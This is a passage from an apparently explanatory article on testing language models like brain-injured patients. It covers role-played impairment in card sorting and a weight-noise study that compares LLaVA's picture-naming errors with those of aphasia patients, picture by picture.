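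Milner could also show that surgery had made her patients worse, because she had tested them beforehand. A model that fails a version of the test may never have been able to pass it. Hao and colleagues tried to imitate damage by asking the models to play someone with a particular impairment. When Claude played someone with poor impulse control, it completed 1.5 categories instead of 5.0. This shows that Claude can act out a description of an impairment, perhaps by drawing on accounts of patients in its training data, but not what would happen if part of the system that sorts the cards stopped working.

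### Comparing errors item by item

Researchers can damage a model directly by adding random noise to its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used this method to study aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain injury. Their patient data came from 88 people with strokes who had repeatedly named the same 175 pictures. The researchers added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and had it name these pictures. They tried different amounts of noise in each of its 40 layers.

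The researchers sorted the answers into correct ones and seven kinds of error. For example, calling a cat a dog is a semantic error, and calling it a mat is a formal error, because the words sound alike. A patient and a model could both make semantic errors 10% of the time but on different pictures. They therefore calculated the rate of each kind of answer for each picture, and correlated the patients' rates with the model's across all 175 pictures.

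LLaVA chooses among words but has no system for assembling speech sounds. The researchers therefore also predicted that it would go wrong on the same pictures as patients when the error comes from choosing a word by its meaning, but not when it depends on sound. The correlations for correct answers and five kinds of error were between 0.32 and 0.50. For the two kinds they expected not to match, formal errors and invented words unrelated to the target, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, neither clearly different from zero. Before any damage, the correlation for correct answers was only 0.13, so the damage made the model's difficulties more like the patients'.

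The separation is less clear than these averages suggest. When the noise was in layer 19, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27, although the best result out of 40 layers will look good partly by chance. Much of the match may also arise because some pictures, such as a stethoscope, are hard for everyone. Yang and colleagues explain the match for invented words that sound like the target this way, and they think patients and the model produce these words by different mechanisms. Excluding failures to answer, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's most common error.

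A similar study of card sorting would damage a model that sorts well, then compare its placements with patients' records card by card. It would need a prediction more specific than that some cards are harder than others. Kopp and colleagues' findings provide one, since their patients were less likely to persist with an old rule when that meant choosing the same key card again. If the damaged model showed the same tendency, differences in card difficulty could not easily explain the resemblance.

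Even then, the patients and the model could sort every card the same way although only the patients knew the new rule. To detect this difference, the researchers would also need to ask both to state the rule.
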